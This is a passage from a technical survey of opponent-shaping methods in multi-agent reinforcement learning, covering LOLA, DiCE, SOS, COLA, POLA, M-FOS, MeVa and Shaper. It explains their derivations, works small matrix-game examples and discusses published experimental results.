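Nekipelov and colleagues estimate from Microsoft's auction data that advertisers commonly bid as much as 40% below their value. The estimated regret was tiny for some listings but well above zero for most, which suggests that the advertisers were still learning. *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016) narrows the range of possible values by choosing the one with the least regret. This gave a unique estimate for all but one of 120 bidders, though a unique estimate isn't necessarily accurate.

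A shaper can't predict how the opponent will respond to a change just by assuming it has low regret, because learners with the same payoffs can adapt at different speeds. *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning* (2020) therefore estimates bidders' values and update rules together. On real auction data, its no-regret models predicted bids better than models in which bidders always best-respond.

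Both approaches to payoff inference can misread an opponent that is itself a shaper. In Game X, a row player that steadily plays Bottom to keep the column player at Right earns 2 per round, while Top would have earned 3 against the same moves. An observer who assumed no regret would wrongly conclude that Bottom earns at least as much as Top.

### Learning without the other player's payoffs

*Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) describes learners as uncoupled when each chooses its strategy using only its own payoffs and the history of play. Naive learners are uncoupled. In 2003, Hart and Mas-Colell proved a limit on what uncoupled learners can do, though the result is easy to overstate.

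Their theorem concerns uncoupled dynamics, in which players adjust their action probabilities continuously, at rates that depend smoothly on everyone's current probabilities and on their own payoffs. According to *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (2026), the theorem states that for some families of games in which every game has a single Nash equilibrium, no uncoupled dynamics converge to the equilibrium in every game. Convergence here means that every path leads to the equilibrium and that the equilibrium is hyperbolically stable, so every eigenvalue of the Jacobian, the matrix describing how small deviations evolve, has a negative real part.

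The proof uses three-player games in which a change in someone else's payoffs moves a player's equilibrium strategy. The player can't see that change, so its rate of adjustment must be zero at all of these equilibria, and hence along an interval of its own strategies. This makes the corresponding diagonal entry of the Jacobian zero. Since this holds for all three players, the eigenvalues add up to zero and can't all have negative real parts.

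Uncoupled learners can still reach equilibrium in particular games, as naive learners do when they end in mutual defection. The theorem also doesn't cover players who experiment at random and remember past play. *Self-stabilizing uncoupled dynamics* (2014) restates later results by Hart and Mas-Colell on such players. Remembering two rounds is enough to reach a pure equilibrium, where nobody randomises, in any game that has one. One round is enough in two-player games without payoff ties, but not in all games.

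Under one rule with a two-round memory, a player repeats its action if the last two rounds were identical and the action was a best response, and otherwise chooses at random. Players who follow this rule search at random until they play the same pure equilibrium twice in a row, and then they stay there. *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays* (2013) points to other procedures, including regret testing, which a player can use without knowing that it has an opponent.

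Such searches can take a very long time. *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) proves that when n players have two actions each, any uncoupled procedure needs a number of rounds exponential in n to guarantee even an approximate equilibrium, if the approximation must be sufficiently close.

These results don't settle whether a shaper needs to know the opponent's payoffs, because a shaper usually isn't trying to reach an equilibrium of the single-round game. But when it probes an opponent, it relies on memory and experimentation, the same methods that get around the 2003 theorem.

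### What each method has to see

In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) write that, among existing shaping methods, LOQA and Advantage Alignment need estimates of how much the opponent values its actions, while M-FOS, Shaper and COALA-PG need to learn to shape over many of the opponent's updates. Lee and colleagues' own method, DUOS, learns an update rule for the agent's policy.

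The table lists what each method needs once any prior training is over. An agent's own history includes the opponent's moves if the agent can see them. Methods that need only this history may still require many training games against other learners beforehand.

| Method | What it needs about the opponent | What it does about the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | Nothing beyond its own history | Treats the opponent as fixed |
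| LOLA, POLA | Parameters, payoffs and learning rule | Computes the next update |
| LOLA, POLA with opponent modelling | Actions, payoffs and learning rule | Fits a policy to the actions |
| LOQA, Advantage Alignment | Payoffs or rewards | Estimates the opponent's values |
| M-FOS | Policy in matrix games; rewards in the Coin Game | Learns the effects of its play by trial and error |
| Shaper, COALA-PG | Nothing beyond its own history | Adapts through a network with memory |
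| DUOS | Nothing beyond its own history and payoffs | Applies an update rule learned in advance |

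## Differentiating through the opponent's next update

An agent that can calculate its opponent's next update can also calculate how that update would change if the agent changed its own policy. In LOLA, Foerster and colleagues add the result of this second calculation to the ordinary gradient.

### Deriving the update

Let ∇₁ and ∇₂ stand for gradients with respect to θ¹ and θ², and let η be the learning rate that agent 1 assumes its opponent has. The derivation has four steps:

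1. Agent 1 tries to increase its return after the opponent's next update, V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²).
2. If the update is small, this return is approximately V¹(θ¹, θ²) + (Δθ²)ᵀ∇₂V¹, the present return plus a linear correction.
3. Agent 1 assumes that the opponent is a naive learner, so Δθ² = η∇₂V².
4. Agent 1 substitutes this into the approximation and differentiates with respect to θ¹.

The last step uses the product rule, because both Δθ² and ∇₂V¹ depend on θ¹. The result is

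∇₁V¹ + η(∇₁∇₂V²)∇₂V¹ + η(∇₁∇₂V¹)∇₂V².

∇₁V¹ is the naive learner's gradient. The middle expression is the shaping term, the product of two factors. ∇₂V¹ measures how much agent 1's return would change if the opponent's parameters changed. The cross-derivative ∇₁∇₂V² measures how a change in agent 1's parameters would change the opponent's gradient, and so the direction in which the opponent learns. The shaping term is zero if changes in the opponent's parameters don't affect agent 1's return, or if changes in agent 1's parameters don't affect the opponent's gradient.

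The last expression is the prediction term. It takes the opponent's update as a fixed forecast and adapts to it, as in Zhang and Lesser's method. Foerster and colleagues dropped it because they were interested in influencing the opponent, so their update is

θ¹ ← θ¹ + δ[∇₁V¹ + η(∇₁∇₂V²)∇₂V¹].

The shaping term doesn't inherently favour cooperation. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose agent 1 cooperates with probability x and the opponent with probability y, regardless of earlier moves. The opponent's gradient is −(1 + x), so more cooperation from agent 1 makes defection more attractive to the opponent. Agent 1's LOLA gradient is −(1 + y) − η(4 − x), which pushes it towards defection more strongly than the naive gradient does. To shape the opponent towards cooperation, agent 1 needs a policy that can reciprocate.

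### Games X and Y

In Games X and Y, the row player's return is p + 2q, where p is its probability of Top and q is the column player's probability of Right. Its own gradient is therefore 1, and its sensitivity to q is 2. The column player's gradient is 1 − 2p in X and 2p − 1 in Y, which makes the cross-derivative −2 in X and 2 in Y. The prediction term is zero in both games because the row player's return contains no product of p and q. Starting from p = q = 0.5, the LOLA gradients are:

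| | Own gradient | Shaping term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game X | 1 | η · 2 · (−2) | 1 − 4η |
| Game Y | 1 | η · 2 · 2 | 1 + 4η |

In Y, the row player moves to Top faster than a naive learner would. In X, it moves to Bottom only if η is above 1/4. The total doesn't depend on p or q, so it then goes all the way to Bottom, the column player moves to Right, and the row player earns 2 per round instead of 1. (The formula leaves out the limits at 0 and 1, so the push towards Bottom continues even when q has reached 1.)

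If the row player uses the true learning rate of the column player we followed earlier, 0.1, its gradient in X is 0.6, and it ends up at Top, like a naive learner. An accurate model of the opponent doesn't help here, because LOLA counts the benefit of only one update. Switching from Top to Bottom lowers the row player's payoff in the current round by 1 and raises the column player's next q by 0.2, which adds only 0.4 to the row player's payoff. An agent that assumed a learning rate of 0.3 would do better with a less accurate model. In practice, η is often a setting that researchers tune rather than an estimate of how fast the opponent learns.

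The threshold also depends on what the parameters are. Suppose the players adjust a and b, where p = σ(a), q = σ(b), and σ is the logistic function. At p = q = 0.5, a small change in either parameter changes the probability by a quarter as much. The row player's own gradient is 1/4, its sensitivity is 1/2, and the cross-derivative in X is −1/8. The total is 1/4 − η/16, so the threshold is η = 4.

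At this point the two thresholds describe equally fast opponents, since a logistic learner with a learning rate of 4 changes q as much as the other kind does with a rate of 1/4. This equivalence breaks down as q changes. Against a logistic learner with η = 5, the row player starts towards Bottom but turns back towards Top once q passes about 0.66. The learner changes q more slowly as q approaches 1, so the row player's calculated gain from influencing it shrinks.

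### What LOLA agents learned

For the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Foerster and colleagues gave each agent five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Each agent got −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. If only one defected, it got 0 and the other got −3. The discount factor γ was 0.96.

With policies this simple, the agents can calculate their returns exactly. If **p**₀ holds the probabilities of the four outcomes in the first round, P the probabilities of moving from one outcome to another, and **r**¹ agent 1's rewards, then

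V¹ = **p**₀ᵀ(I − γP)⁻¹**r**¹.

The researchers also tested versions of both learners that estimate gradients from sampled play. Their second game was repeated matching pennies, a zero-sum game in which one player wins if the coins match and the other wins if they don't. Its only equilibrium is for both to choose heads half the time. The table gives the results at the end of 50 training runs.

| Both agents | Average reward, Prisoner's Dilemma | Tit-for-tat | Equilibrium play, matching pennies |
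|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, exact | −1.98 | 20.8% | 0% |
| LOLA, exact | −1.06 | 81.0% | 98.8% |
| Naive, sampled | −1.98 | 20.0% | 13.2% |
| LOLA, sampled | −1.17 | 66.4% | 93.2% |

The rewards are easier to interpret than the tit-for-tat percentages. If both naive agents had played tit-for-tat in a fifth of their runs, their average reward would have been about −1.8, so the percentages must use a looser definition of tit-for-tat. But judging by their rewards, the LOLA agents almost certainly cooperated most of the time. In matching pennies, every pair earns 0 on average, but the rewards were more stable with LOLA. Their standard deviation was 0.37 for exact naive learners and 0.02 for exact LOLA agents.

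When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, the LOLA agent earned −1.28 and the naive learner earned −1.54. Both did better than two naive learners playing each other, but the LOLA agent gained more. Foerster and colleagues also tried a second-order agent, which assumes that its opponent uses LOLA. It earned −1.17 against a LOLA agent, less than the −1.04 that a LOLA agent would have earned against the same opponent.

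In a tournament with 1,000 episodes of 200 rounds per pairing, exact LOLA had the highest average return in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Its opponents included two forms of Q-learning and two policy-improvement methods. In matching pennies it ranked in the middle, roughly as one would expect, because a zero-sum game has no joint gain for a shaper to bring about.

The Coin Game experiment tested whether LOLA works when every gradient has to be estimated from play instead of calculated exactly. The agents were recurrent neural networks, which carry a memory from step to step. LOLA agents still learned to favour their own coins, but each update used a batch of 4,000 sampled episodes.

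### Estimating the cross-derivative from play

An agent that can't calculate returns exactly can still estimate the cross-derivative. The probability of an episode is a product that includes both players' action probabilities. Differentiating it once for each player brings down one sum of log-probability gradients per player, which gives

∇₁∇₂V² = E[ Σₜ γᵗr²ₜ (Σ_{l≤t} ∇₁ log π¹(u¹ₗ|sₗ)) (Σ_{l≤t} ∇₂ log π²(u²ₗ|sₗ))ᵀ ].

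The superscripts number the agents, so r²ₜ is the opponent's reward in round t. The estimate is correct on average, but it is very noisy because it multiplies two random sums that grow with the length of the episode. Suppose each policy has one logistic parameter and picks each action half the time. Each round then adds either 0.5 or −0.5 to each sum. After 100 rounds, each sum has a standard deviation of 5, and their product has a standard deviation of 25. To reduce the product's standard deviation to 5, the agent would have to average over 25 times as many episodes. The agent then multiplies the result by ∇₂V¹, which is another noisy estimate.

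The standard method fails when learning libraries automatically differentiate the opponent's estimated update. The usual estimate of the opponent's gradient multiplies the log-probability gradients of its actions by the rewards that followed. That expression doesn't contain θ¹, which only affects which episodes the agents are likely to sample. The software therefore gets zero when it differentiates with respect to θ¹, and the shaping term disappears.

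*DiCE* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2018) shows the same kind of error in a small example. A coin lands heads with probability θ, and the payoff is 1 − θ for heads and 1 + θ for tails. The expected payoff is 1 + θ − 2θ², so its second derivative is −4. The standard method gets the first derivative right but gives −2 for the second, because it treats part of the payoff as a fixed sample.

Their solution is to multiply each reward by

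□ₜ = exp(τₜ − ⊥(τₜ)),

where τₜ is the sum of the log-probabilities of all actions up to round t. The operator ⊥ returns its input unchanged but tells the software to treat it as a constant. The factor □ₜ therefore always equals 1, and the estimated return stays the same. Its derivative, however, is the gradient of τₜ, exactly what the standard method loses. This still works when the software differentiates a second or third time.

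A LOLA agent can then use the following procedure for each update:

1. Make a copy of the opponent's parameters.
2. Sample episodes between the agent's own policy and the copy.
3. Move the copy by one naive learning step, keeping track of how the step depends on θ¹.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the copy has taken K learning steps.
5. Sample new episodes against the final copy and differentiate the agent's own return through all K steps.

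The extra look-ahead steps help with the problem in Game X. When the column player's learning rate is 0.1, looking ahead K steps gives the row player a gradient of 1 − 0.4K at p = q = 0.5. With three steps the gradient is −0.2, so the row player moves towards Bottom without exaggerating the column player's learning rate.

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with 150-step episodes, agents using DiCE learned to cooperate at a batch size of 64. Agents using the original estimator did not learn stably with batches that small. The agents assumed an opponent step size of 1, although the actual learning rate was 0.3. The comparison covered five runs.

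The improvement more likely comes from the baseline that DiCE subtracts to reduce noise than from restoring missing terms. Foerster and colleagues found the baseline essential for accurate estimates, and the original LOLA estimator, which was derived by hand, already had the right average. Direct differentiation also avoids LOLA's linear approximation of the return. *Loaded DiCE* (2019) reduces noise further by letting a critic's estimates replace sampled returns, but the critic can introduce bias.

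### Lost equilibria and "arrogance"

Even with exact gradients, two LOLA agents can make each other worse off. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, show this with two riders who sit on a tandem facing opposite directions. They push with forces x and y, each positive in the direction that rider faces, and their payoffs are

V¹ = 2x − (x + y)² and V² = 2y − (x + y)².

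Each rider likes to push forwards, but both suffer when the forces don't cancel. Both riders' naive gradients are 2 − 2s, where s = x + y, so naive learners stop when s is 1, with an average payoff of 0.

LOLA agents don't stop there. When s is 1, each rider's naive gradient is zero, and so is the update it predicts for the other, but the shaping term is 4η. If one rider pushes harder, the other's gradient falls, so the first expects the second to ease off. Each rider reasons this way about the other, and both push harder. With the prediction term included, they can only come to rest at

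s = (1 − 2η)/(1 − 4η).

When η is 0.1, this is 4/3, and the average payoff is −4/9. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant".

Removing the shaping term would solve the problem. The remaining method, which Letcher and colleagues call LookAhead, leaves an equilibrium alone because every predicted update there is zero. But LookAhead agents mostly defect in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS) instead gives the shaping term a weight w between 0 and 1:

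∇₁V¹ + η(∇₁∇₂V¹)∇₂V² + w·η(∇₁∇₂V²)∇₂V¹.

To choose w, the algorithm puts all the players' LookAhead updates into one long vector g and all their shaping terms into another vector s̃. Two rules each give a limit on w, and the algorithm uses the smaller one.

- If g and s̃ point in broadly opposite directions (g·s̃ < 0), w can be at most a‖g‖²/|g·s̃|, where a is a constant between 0 and 1. This keeps the combined update pointing broadly the same way as LookAhead.
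- If the players' naive gradients together have a length below a constant b, w can be at most the square of that length. Shaping therefore fades out near an equilibrium.

Letcher and colleagues prove that if all players use SOS with a small enough learning rate, they can only converge to points where every naive gradient is zero. They also prove that players who start close enough to a stable point of this kind will converge to it. Stability here is a condition on second derivatives, similar to the condition for a local minimum of a single function. The proof requires the matrix of those derivatives to be invertible.

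Over 300 runs of the tandem game, SOS agents reached an average payoff of 0, while LOLA agents got −4/9, as the formula predicts. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, SOS and LOLA agents earned almost the same and mostly played tit-for-tat.

The safeguard can also limit shaping that would be beneficial. Suppose both players in Game X use SOS with η = 0.3 and a = 0.5, starting from p = q = 0.5. The LookAhead updates are 1 for the row player and −0.6 for the column player, and the shaping terms are −1.2 and 0. The first rule limits w to 0.5 × 1.36/1.2, or about 0.57. The row player's gradient is then 0.32, towards Top, whereas full shaping would have made it −0.2, towards Bottom. This happens because SOS measures safety by agreement with LookAhead, which in Game X moves the row player towards the worse action.

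### When the opponent is also a shaper

A natural explanation for the riders' mistake is that each wrongly thinks the other is naive. A second-order agent corrects this by assuming that the other uses LOLA, a third-order agent assumes that the other is second-order, and so on. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) shows that if this sequence converges, its limit is consistent under some technical conditions, meaning that each agent correctly predicts the other's update.

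But the sequence need not converge. In the tandem game with η = 1, if the riders start at the equilibrium s = 1, a naive rider changes its force by 0, a first-order LOLA rider by 4, a second-order rider by 12 and a third-order rider by 28. Each order also requires another layer of derivatives.

Willi and colleagues therefore look for consistent updates directly. Let f₁ and f₂ be functions that give each player's update for any pair of parameters. They are consistent if

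f₁(θ¹, θ²) = η∇₁[V¹(θ¹, θ² + f₂(θ¹, θ²))]

and the same equation holds with the players swapped. COLA represents the two functions as neural networks. It samples many pairs of parameters, measures the difference between the two sides of each equation, and trains the networks to make the differences small. The trained networks then update the agents' policies. This needs only second derivatives, but it does need both players' payoffs and parameters.

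Consistency turns out not to cure arrogance. When η is 1, the tandem game has these two consistent solutions, among others:

f₁ = f₂ = 1 − s/2, and f₁ = f₂ = −2 − 2s.

If both riders use 1 − s/2, their total force reaches 2 after one update and stays there, with an average payoff of −2. If both use −2 − 2s, they stay put only at s = −1, and from anywhere else each update triples their distance from that point. In both cases, each rider predicts the other perfectly, yet the updates move them away from the equilibria at s = 1. Willi and colleagues prove more generally that, for any η, no linear consistent solution of this game preserves more than one of its stable points. The example also shows that consistency doesn't determine a unique update, although in their experiments separately trained networks usually learned similar updates.

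COLA seems to work better at large values of η. In a simple zero-sum game with payoffs −xy and xy, any linear consistent update converges to the equilibrium for every positive η, while LOLA and SOS diverge when η is above 1. The methods were also compared in an ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. COLA was the only method that reliably reached an equal split at a high η. At low η, all the methods ended with an unequal split.

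The results for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma are less clear. Every method learned to defect when η was 0.03, but when it was 1, COLA agents earned close to the joint maximum with policies that resembled a noisy tit-for-tat. The trained networks were not especially consistent, however. Their average error at η = 1 was 1.06, far below fourth-order LOLA's 381, but at η = 0.03 it was 0.16, well above ordinary LOLA's 0.002. It is therefore hard to say how much of the cooperation came from consistency.

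### The same policy in different parameters

The choice of parameters can also determine whether LOLA agents cooperate. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Zhao and colleagues transformed the usual table of five logistic parameters with an invertible matrix, so the agents could still represent exactly the same policies. LOLA agents always learned tit-for-tat with the original parameters, given suitable settings, but never with the transformed ones.

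Their repair starts from another way of describing a gradient step. Moving by λ∇V is the same as maximising a linear approximation of V minus a penalty of ‖change in θ‖²/(2λ). POLA replaces this with a penalty on changes in the policy itself. For each candidate policy θ¹″, the agent first works out how the opponent would respond:

θ²′ = argmax over θ²″ of [ V²(θ¹″, θ²″) − β_in · D(π_θ², π_θ²″) ].

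It then chooses the candidate that does best against that response:

θ¹′ = argmax over θ¹″ of [ V¹(θ¹″, θ²′) − β_out · D(π_θ¹, π_θ¹″) ].

D measures the difference between two policies' action probabilities, and the β constants set how heavily that difference is penalised. These expressions depend only on how the policies behave. Zhao and colleagues prove that agents with the same behaviour before the update also have the same behaviour after it, provided each maximum is unique. LOLA is the special case that uses linear approximations and measures distance between parameters.

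If D in Game X is the squared change in the probability of an action, the column player's predicted move is (1 − 2p″)/(2β_in), where p″ is the candidate probability of Top. The row player moves towards Bottom when β_in is below 2, whether the players describe their policies with probabilities or logistic parameters. POLA still needs an accurate prediction of the size of the column player's response. If the real column player takes gradient steps in a logistic parameter, its moves will shrink as q nears 1, so no single value of β_in will predict them all.

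The full maximisation usually takes too much computation, so Zhao and colleagues approximate it. Outer POLA predicts the opponent's update with one ordinary gradient step, then takes repeated steps on the agent's own penalised objective. POLA-DiCE approximates both the agent's and the opponent's maximisations with a fixed number of gradient steps, using sampled episodes.

The experiments ran outer POLA 20 times per setting and varied the benefit of cooperating. A run counted as tit-for-tat, under a fairly generous definition, if the agents earned over 80% of the best joint reward and each agent cooperated less than 65% of the time after the other defected. Outer POLA found tit-for-tat with both tables and neural networks, and it kept most of its success with the mixed parameters. LOLA agents with neural networks failed when the benefit of cooperating was small.

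The difference was also clear when recurrent networks saw the whole history of play. Over ten runs, POLA-DiCE agents nearly always cooperated with each other, while LOLA-DiCE agents often learned permanent defection. The POLA agents defected with high probability against an opponent that always defected, so their cooperation was not unconditional. In a Coin Game on a three-by-three grid, they came close to the highest cooperative score and again defected against such an opponent.

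With K steps for the opponent and M for the agent, POLA-DiCE collects M(K + 1) batches of episodes per update, whereas LOLA-DiCE collects K + 1. When Zhao and colleagues reused episodes across the agent's own steps to save samples, cooperation became much less reliable. The extra steps also make the two methods harder to compare, because some of POLA's advantage may come from them rather than from its independence of how policies are parameterized.

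The repairs don't combine automatically. Zhao and colleagues point out that POLA agents still wrongly predict each other's updates, while SOS and COLA still depend on the choice of parameters. More recently, *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games* (2024) still assumes, as LOLA does, direct access to the opponent's learning algorithm, rewards and gradients.

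## Optimising over many of the opponent's updates

LOLA gives agent 1 credit for its effect on the opponent's next update, or on a few updates with a longer lookahead. Agent 1 can instead maximise its total return in the meta-game, which counts its effects over the opponent's whole learning lifetime.

### Shaping as a single-agent problem

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) describes the meta-game in standard reinforcement learning terms. One step of the meta-game is one episode of the underlying game.

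- The state consists of both players' current policies, θ¹ and θ².
- Agent 1's action is its choice of policy for the next episode.
- The reward is agent 1's return in that episode, V¹(θ¹, θ²).
- The dynamics are the opponent's learning rule, which produces its next θ².

If the opponent's learning rule is fixed, optimising over many of its updates is the ordinary single-agent problem described earlier. Agent 1 can compare the total reward from different ways of playing without knowing the rule or differentiating through it. If agent 1 can't see θ², it needs memory to infer the opponent's policy from play.

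In the twenty-episode version of Game X from earlier, the most the row player can earn with a fixed policy is 29, by always playing Bottom. A policy that changes between episodes can earn 34.2. It plays Bottom for ten episodes, until q reaches 1, then alternates Top and Bottom for six episodes and plays Top in the last four. When q is 1, Top earns 3 and lowers q to 0.9. The next Bottom earns 1.8 and brings q back to 1. Alternating therefore averages 2.4 per episode, compared with 2 for playing only Bottom while q is 1. Near the end, few episodes remain in which a high q could help, so the row player plays Top every time for the extra point.

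The methods below differ in what they let agent 1 change between episodes and in how they search for good behaviour.

### One policy for the opponent's whole lifetime

Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022), in *The Good Shepherd*, use the simplest option, a shaper whose policy stays fixed while the opponent learns. Their training procedure has an inner and an outer loop:

1. Start an opponent with a random policy.
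2. Let it take 50 gradient steps against the shaper's fixed policy, and add up the shaper's returns along the way.
3. Change the shaper's policy to increase that total, and start again with a new opponent.

In one version, the shaper differentiates through all 50 of the opponent's steps. The other version uses evolution strategies, a method that needs only the totals. It runs 256 lifetimes, each with a different random change εᵢ to the shaper's parameters, and estimates the gradient as

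(1/Nσ) · Σᵢ εᵢRᵢ,

where Rᵢ is the total that change i earned, N is 256 and σ is the typical size of a change. The parameters therefore move towards changes that earned more.

Balaguer and colleagues tested both versions on 12 symmetric two-player, two-action games. They compared the shaper with well-known policies such as tit-for-tat and always defecting, and they also compared the differentiable version with LOLA. The shaper matched the best alternative in 11 games and clearly beat it in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

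They also trained a shaper to improve other people's welfare. Four participants each decide how much of their money to put into a common pool, which grows by a factor of 1.6, and the shaper decides how to divide it. If it divides the pool equally, a participant who contributes 1 gets only 0.4 of it back, so keeping the money pays better. The shaper's reward was the participants' average payoff. After training on simulated learners, it raised welfare more than dividing the pool equally, randomly or in proportion to contributions.

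The result also held in an experiment with people, in which 236 groups of four played ten rounds under each rule. This is encouraging, because nobody had fitted the simulated learners to human behaviour. But when participants dropped out, the researchers replaced them with random actions and later removed those actions from the analysis. This affected 39% of responses, so the human result is weaker evidence than 236 complete groups would have provided.

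### Choosing a new policy for every episode

Lu and colleagues' method, M-FOS, trains a meta-policy, which picks agent 1's policy for each episode. In games with small policies, the meta-policy is a neural network that takes both players' probabilities of cooperating as input and outputs agent 1's probabilities for the next episode. Lu and colleagues trained it over lifetimes of 100 episodes. They used either PPO, the policy-gradient method that limits each update, or a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly makes random changes to the best networks found so far.

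The table shows average rewards per round in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation earns −1 and mutual defection −2. M-MAML is a comparison method that learns a good starting policy and then updates it like a naive learner.

| Opponent | M-FOS earns | Opponent earns |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| M-MAML | −0.67 | −1.86 |
| Another M-FOS agent | −1.01 | −1.01 |

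LOLA earned only −1.30 against the naive learner, even though it had an exact model of how that learner updates. M-FOS first played roughly tit-for-tat until the naive learner cooperated. It then alternated between an extortion-like policy and defection, much as in Game X.

The naive learner scored −2.14, although it could have guaranteed itself at least −2 by always defecting. M-FOS therefore exploited the learner's need to take many small steps to find its best response, as well as offering it a deal worth accepting.

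To remove that weakness, Lu and colleagues built an opponent that is given M-FOS's next policy in advance and takes a thousand gradient steps towards the best response. M-FOS still earned −0.71. The two players' payoffs now lay close to a straight line that favoured M-FOS. This pattern is characteristic of zero-determinant extortion, a family of policies that Press and Dyson discovered in 2012.

M-FOS's result against LOLA depends on the training algorithm. Lu and colleagues reported the better of PPO and the genetic algorithm for each pairing. With the genetic algorithm, M-FOS exploited LOLA, as the table shows. With PPO, M-FOS received −1.03 and LOLA received −1.02, so they essentially cooperated. The meta-game evidently allows very different outcomes against the same opponent, and a given training run may not reach the one with the highest reward for M-FOS.

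In matching pennies, where the reward for each round is 1 or −1, M-FOS won about 0.2 per round from each of the other three methods. LOLA won 0.02 per round from a naive learner because it settled at the equilibrium, while M-FOS kept moving the learner away from the equilibrium.

The game of Chicken shows how much the first move can matter. Two players drive at each other, and each chooses to swerve or go straight. If both go straight, each loses 100. After a single update, LOLA usually went straight. M-FOS started from a random policy, so it couldn't prevent this, and it earned −0.94 while LOLA earned 0.87. When Lu and colleagues let M-FOS choose its starting policy as well, it earned 0.5 and LOLA earned −1.5.

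For the Coin Game, Lu and colleagues split the agent into two recurrent networks. One processes the last episode and outputs a short list of numbers, which the other takes as an extra input while it plays the next episode. Over 16 episodes of 16 steps, M-FOS earned 44.26 against a PPO learner, which earned −24.62. Two PPO learners playing each other earned 4.25 each, and two M-FOS agents earned 20.56 each.

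When two M-FOS agents train together, neither faces a fixed learning rule. Each improves its meta-policy while treating the other's as fixed, so both are naive learners at the meta level. The outcome again depends heavily on where they start. Lu and colleagues therefore began by pairing each agent only with naive learners and gradually replaced these with other M-FOS agents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this led mostly to tit-for-tat.

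### Following the gradient of long-run value

M-FOS can replace its whole policy between episodes. Cooijmans, Aghajohari and Courville object in *Meta-Value Learning* (2023) that this is no longer gradual learning and that M-FOS uses sudden changes to derail slower learners. Their method, MeVa, still moves agent 1's policy in small gradient steps, but follows the gradient of the policy's long-run value instead of the current return.

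Let W(θ¹, θ²) be the discounted sum of agent 1's returns in the current episode and all later ones. It satisfies

W(θ¹, θ²) = V¹(θ¹, θ²) + γ · W(θ¹ + α∇₁W, θ²′),

where θ²′ is the opponent's next policy, α is agent 1's step size, and γ discounts whole episodes. The equation takes agent 1's own future updates into account, which LOLA does not. If the opponent also uses MeVa, the equation describes its updates correctly too.

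W appears on both sides of the equation, so agent 1 can't calculate it directly. Cooijmans and colleagues train a network to estimate it. After each update, they compare the network's estimate for the old policies with the return just earned plus γ times the estimate for the new policies, then adjust the network to reduce the difference. Agent 1 moves its policy along the gradient of the estimate.

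In Game X, a small increase in p raises the row player's payoff by the same amount in every episode. It also lowers q by 0.2 times that amount at every update of the column player. As long as neither probability reaches its limits, the gradient of W is proportional to

1 − 0.4γ/(1 − γ).

This is negative when γ is above 5/7, or about 0.71. A row player that values the future more than that moves towards Bottom without having to exaggerate the column player's learning rate, which one-step LOLA had to do.

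In a tournament on small repeated games, MeVa agents learned extortion in the Prisoner's Dilemma and exploited their opponents' learning in matching pennies. These experiments used exact returns, so they don't show how well the method works when an agent has to estimate returns from play. The network also needs the opponent's parameters as input. Cooijmans and colleagues report that training converged reliably, but note that similar methods aren't guaranteed to converge in general-sum games.

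### Memory within and across episodes

An agent that sees only actions needs to remember two kinds of information, which *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024) calls history and context. History is what has happened so far in the current episode, which the agent needs in order to respond to a defection. Context is what happened in earlier episodes, which shows how the opponent has been changing.

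M-FOS uses a separate network for each kind of memory. The Good Shepherd has neither kind, apart from the last round's moves when the game displays them. Khan and colleagues' own method, Shaper, uses one recurrent network for both. The researchers reset the network's internal memory only when a new opponent arrives, so it carries over from episode to episode. The opponent plays many copies of the game in parallel and learns from all of them, so the network can also mix its memory in each copy with the average over all copies. Averaging made little difference to Shaper in the matrix games, but it sped up M-FOS in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

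Khan and colleagues trained Shaper with evolution strategies and tested it on longer versions of the usual matrix games, on the Coin Game, and on grid games called "in the Matrix". In the grid games, agents collect cooperate and defect tokens, and one agent can fire a beam at the other to start an interaction. Both then receive Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, where each agent's share of cooperate tokens is its probability of cooperating. Each cell below gives the shaper's reward, then the naive learner's. The bottom row shows two naive learners that trained together.

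| Method | Prisoner's Dilemma, per round | Matching pennies, per round | Coin Game, per episode | Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix, per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaper | −0.1, −2.8 | 0.9, −0.9 | 4.63, −3.35 | 22.44, 21.49 |
| M-FOS, evolution | −0.6, −2.3 | 0.8, −0.8 | 3.13, 2.27 | 15.49, 23.88 |
| Good Shepherd | −1.0, −1.3 | 0.0, 0.0 | 5.44, −4.17 | 16.16, 24.35 |
| Naive learners | −2.0, −2.0 | 0.0, 0.0 | 0.47, 0.26 | 5.56, 5.56 |

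Matching pennies shows most clearly why memory matters. Without memory, the Good Shepherd can't react as the learner changes, and the learner can always protect itself by choosing at random. Shaper and M-FOS can track the learner's changes and keep an advantage over it. In the Coin Game, the Good Shepherd scored higher than Shaper, which Khan and colleagues attribute to a flaw in the game that lets agents without memory infer past moves from the current positions.

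In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the learner earned −2.8 against Shaper, far below the −2 it could have secured by defecting. Shaper's success there depends heavily on flaws in how this learner updates, and a learner that protected itself better would probably lose much less.

The grid version turned out better for both agents, which earned about four times as much as two naive learners. In the first 20 episodes of a lifetime, Shaper picked up nearly all the tokens, especially the defect tokens. This left mostly cooperate tokens for the learner, which then earned rewards while playing cooperatively. In Khan and colleagues' figures, the joint total was higher than with any other shaping method, but the learner earned more when it faced M-FOS or the Good Shepherd. This contradicts their claim that Shaper gave the best result for both players.

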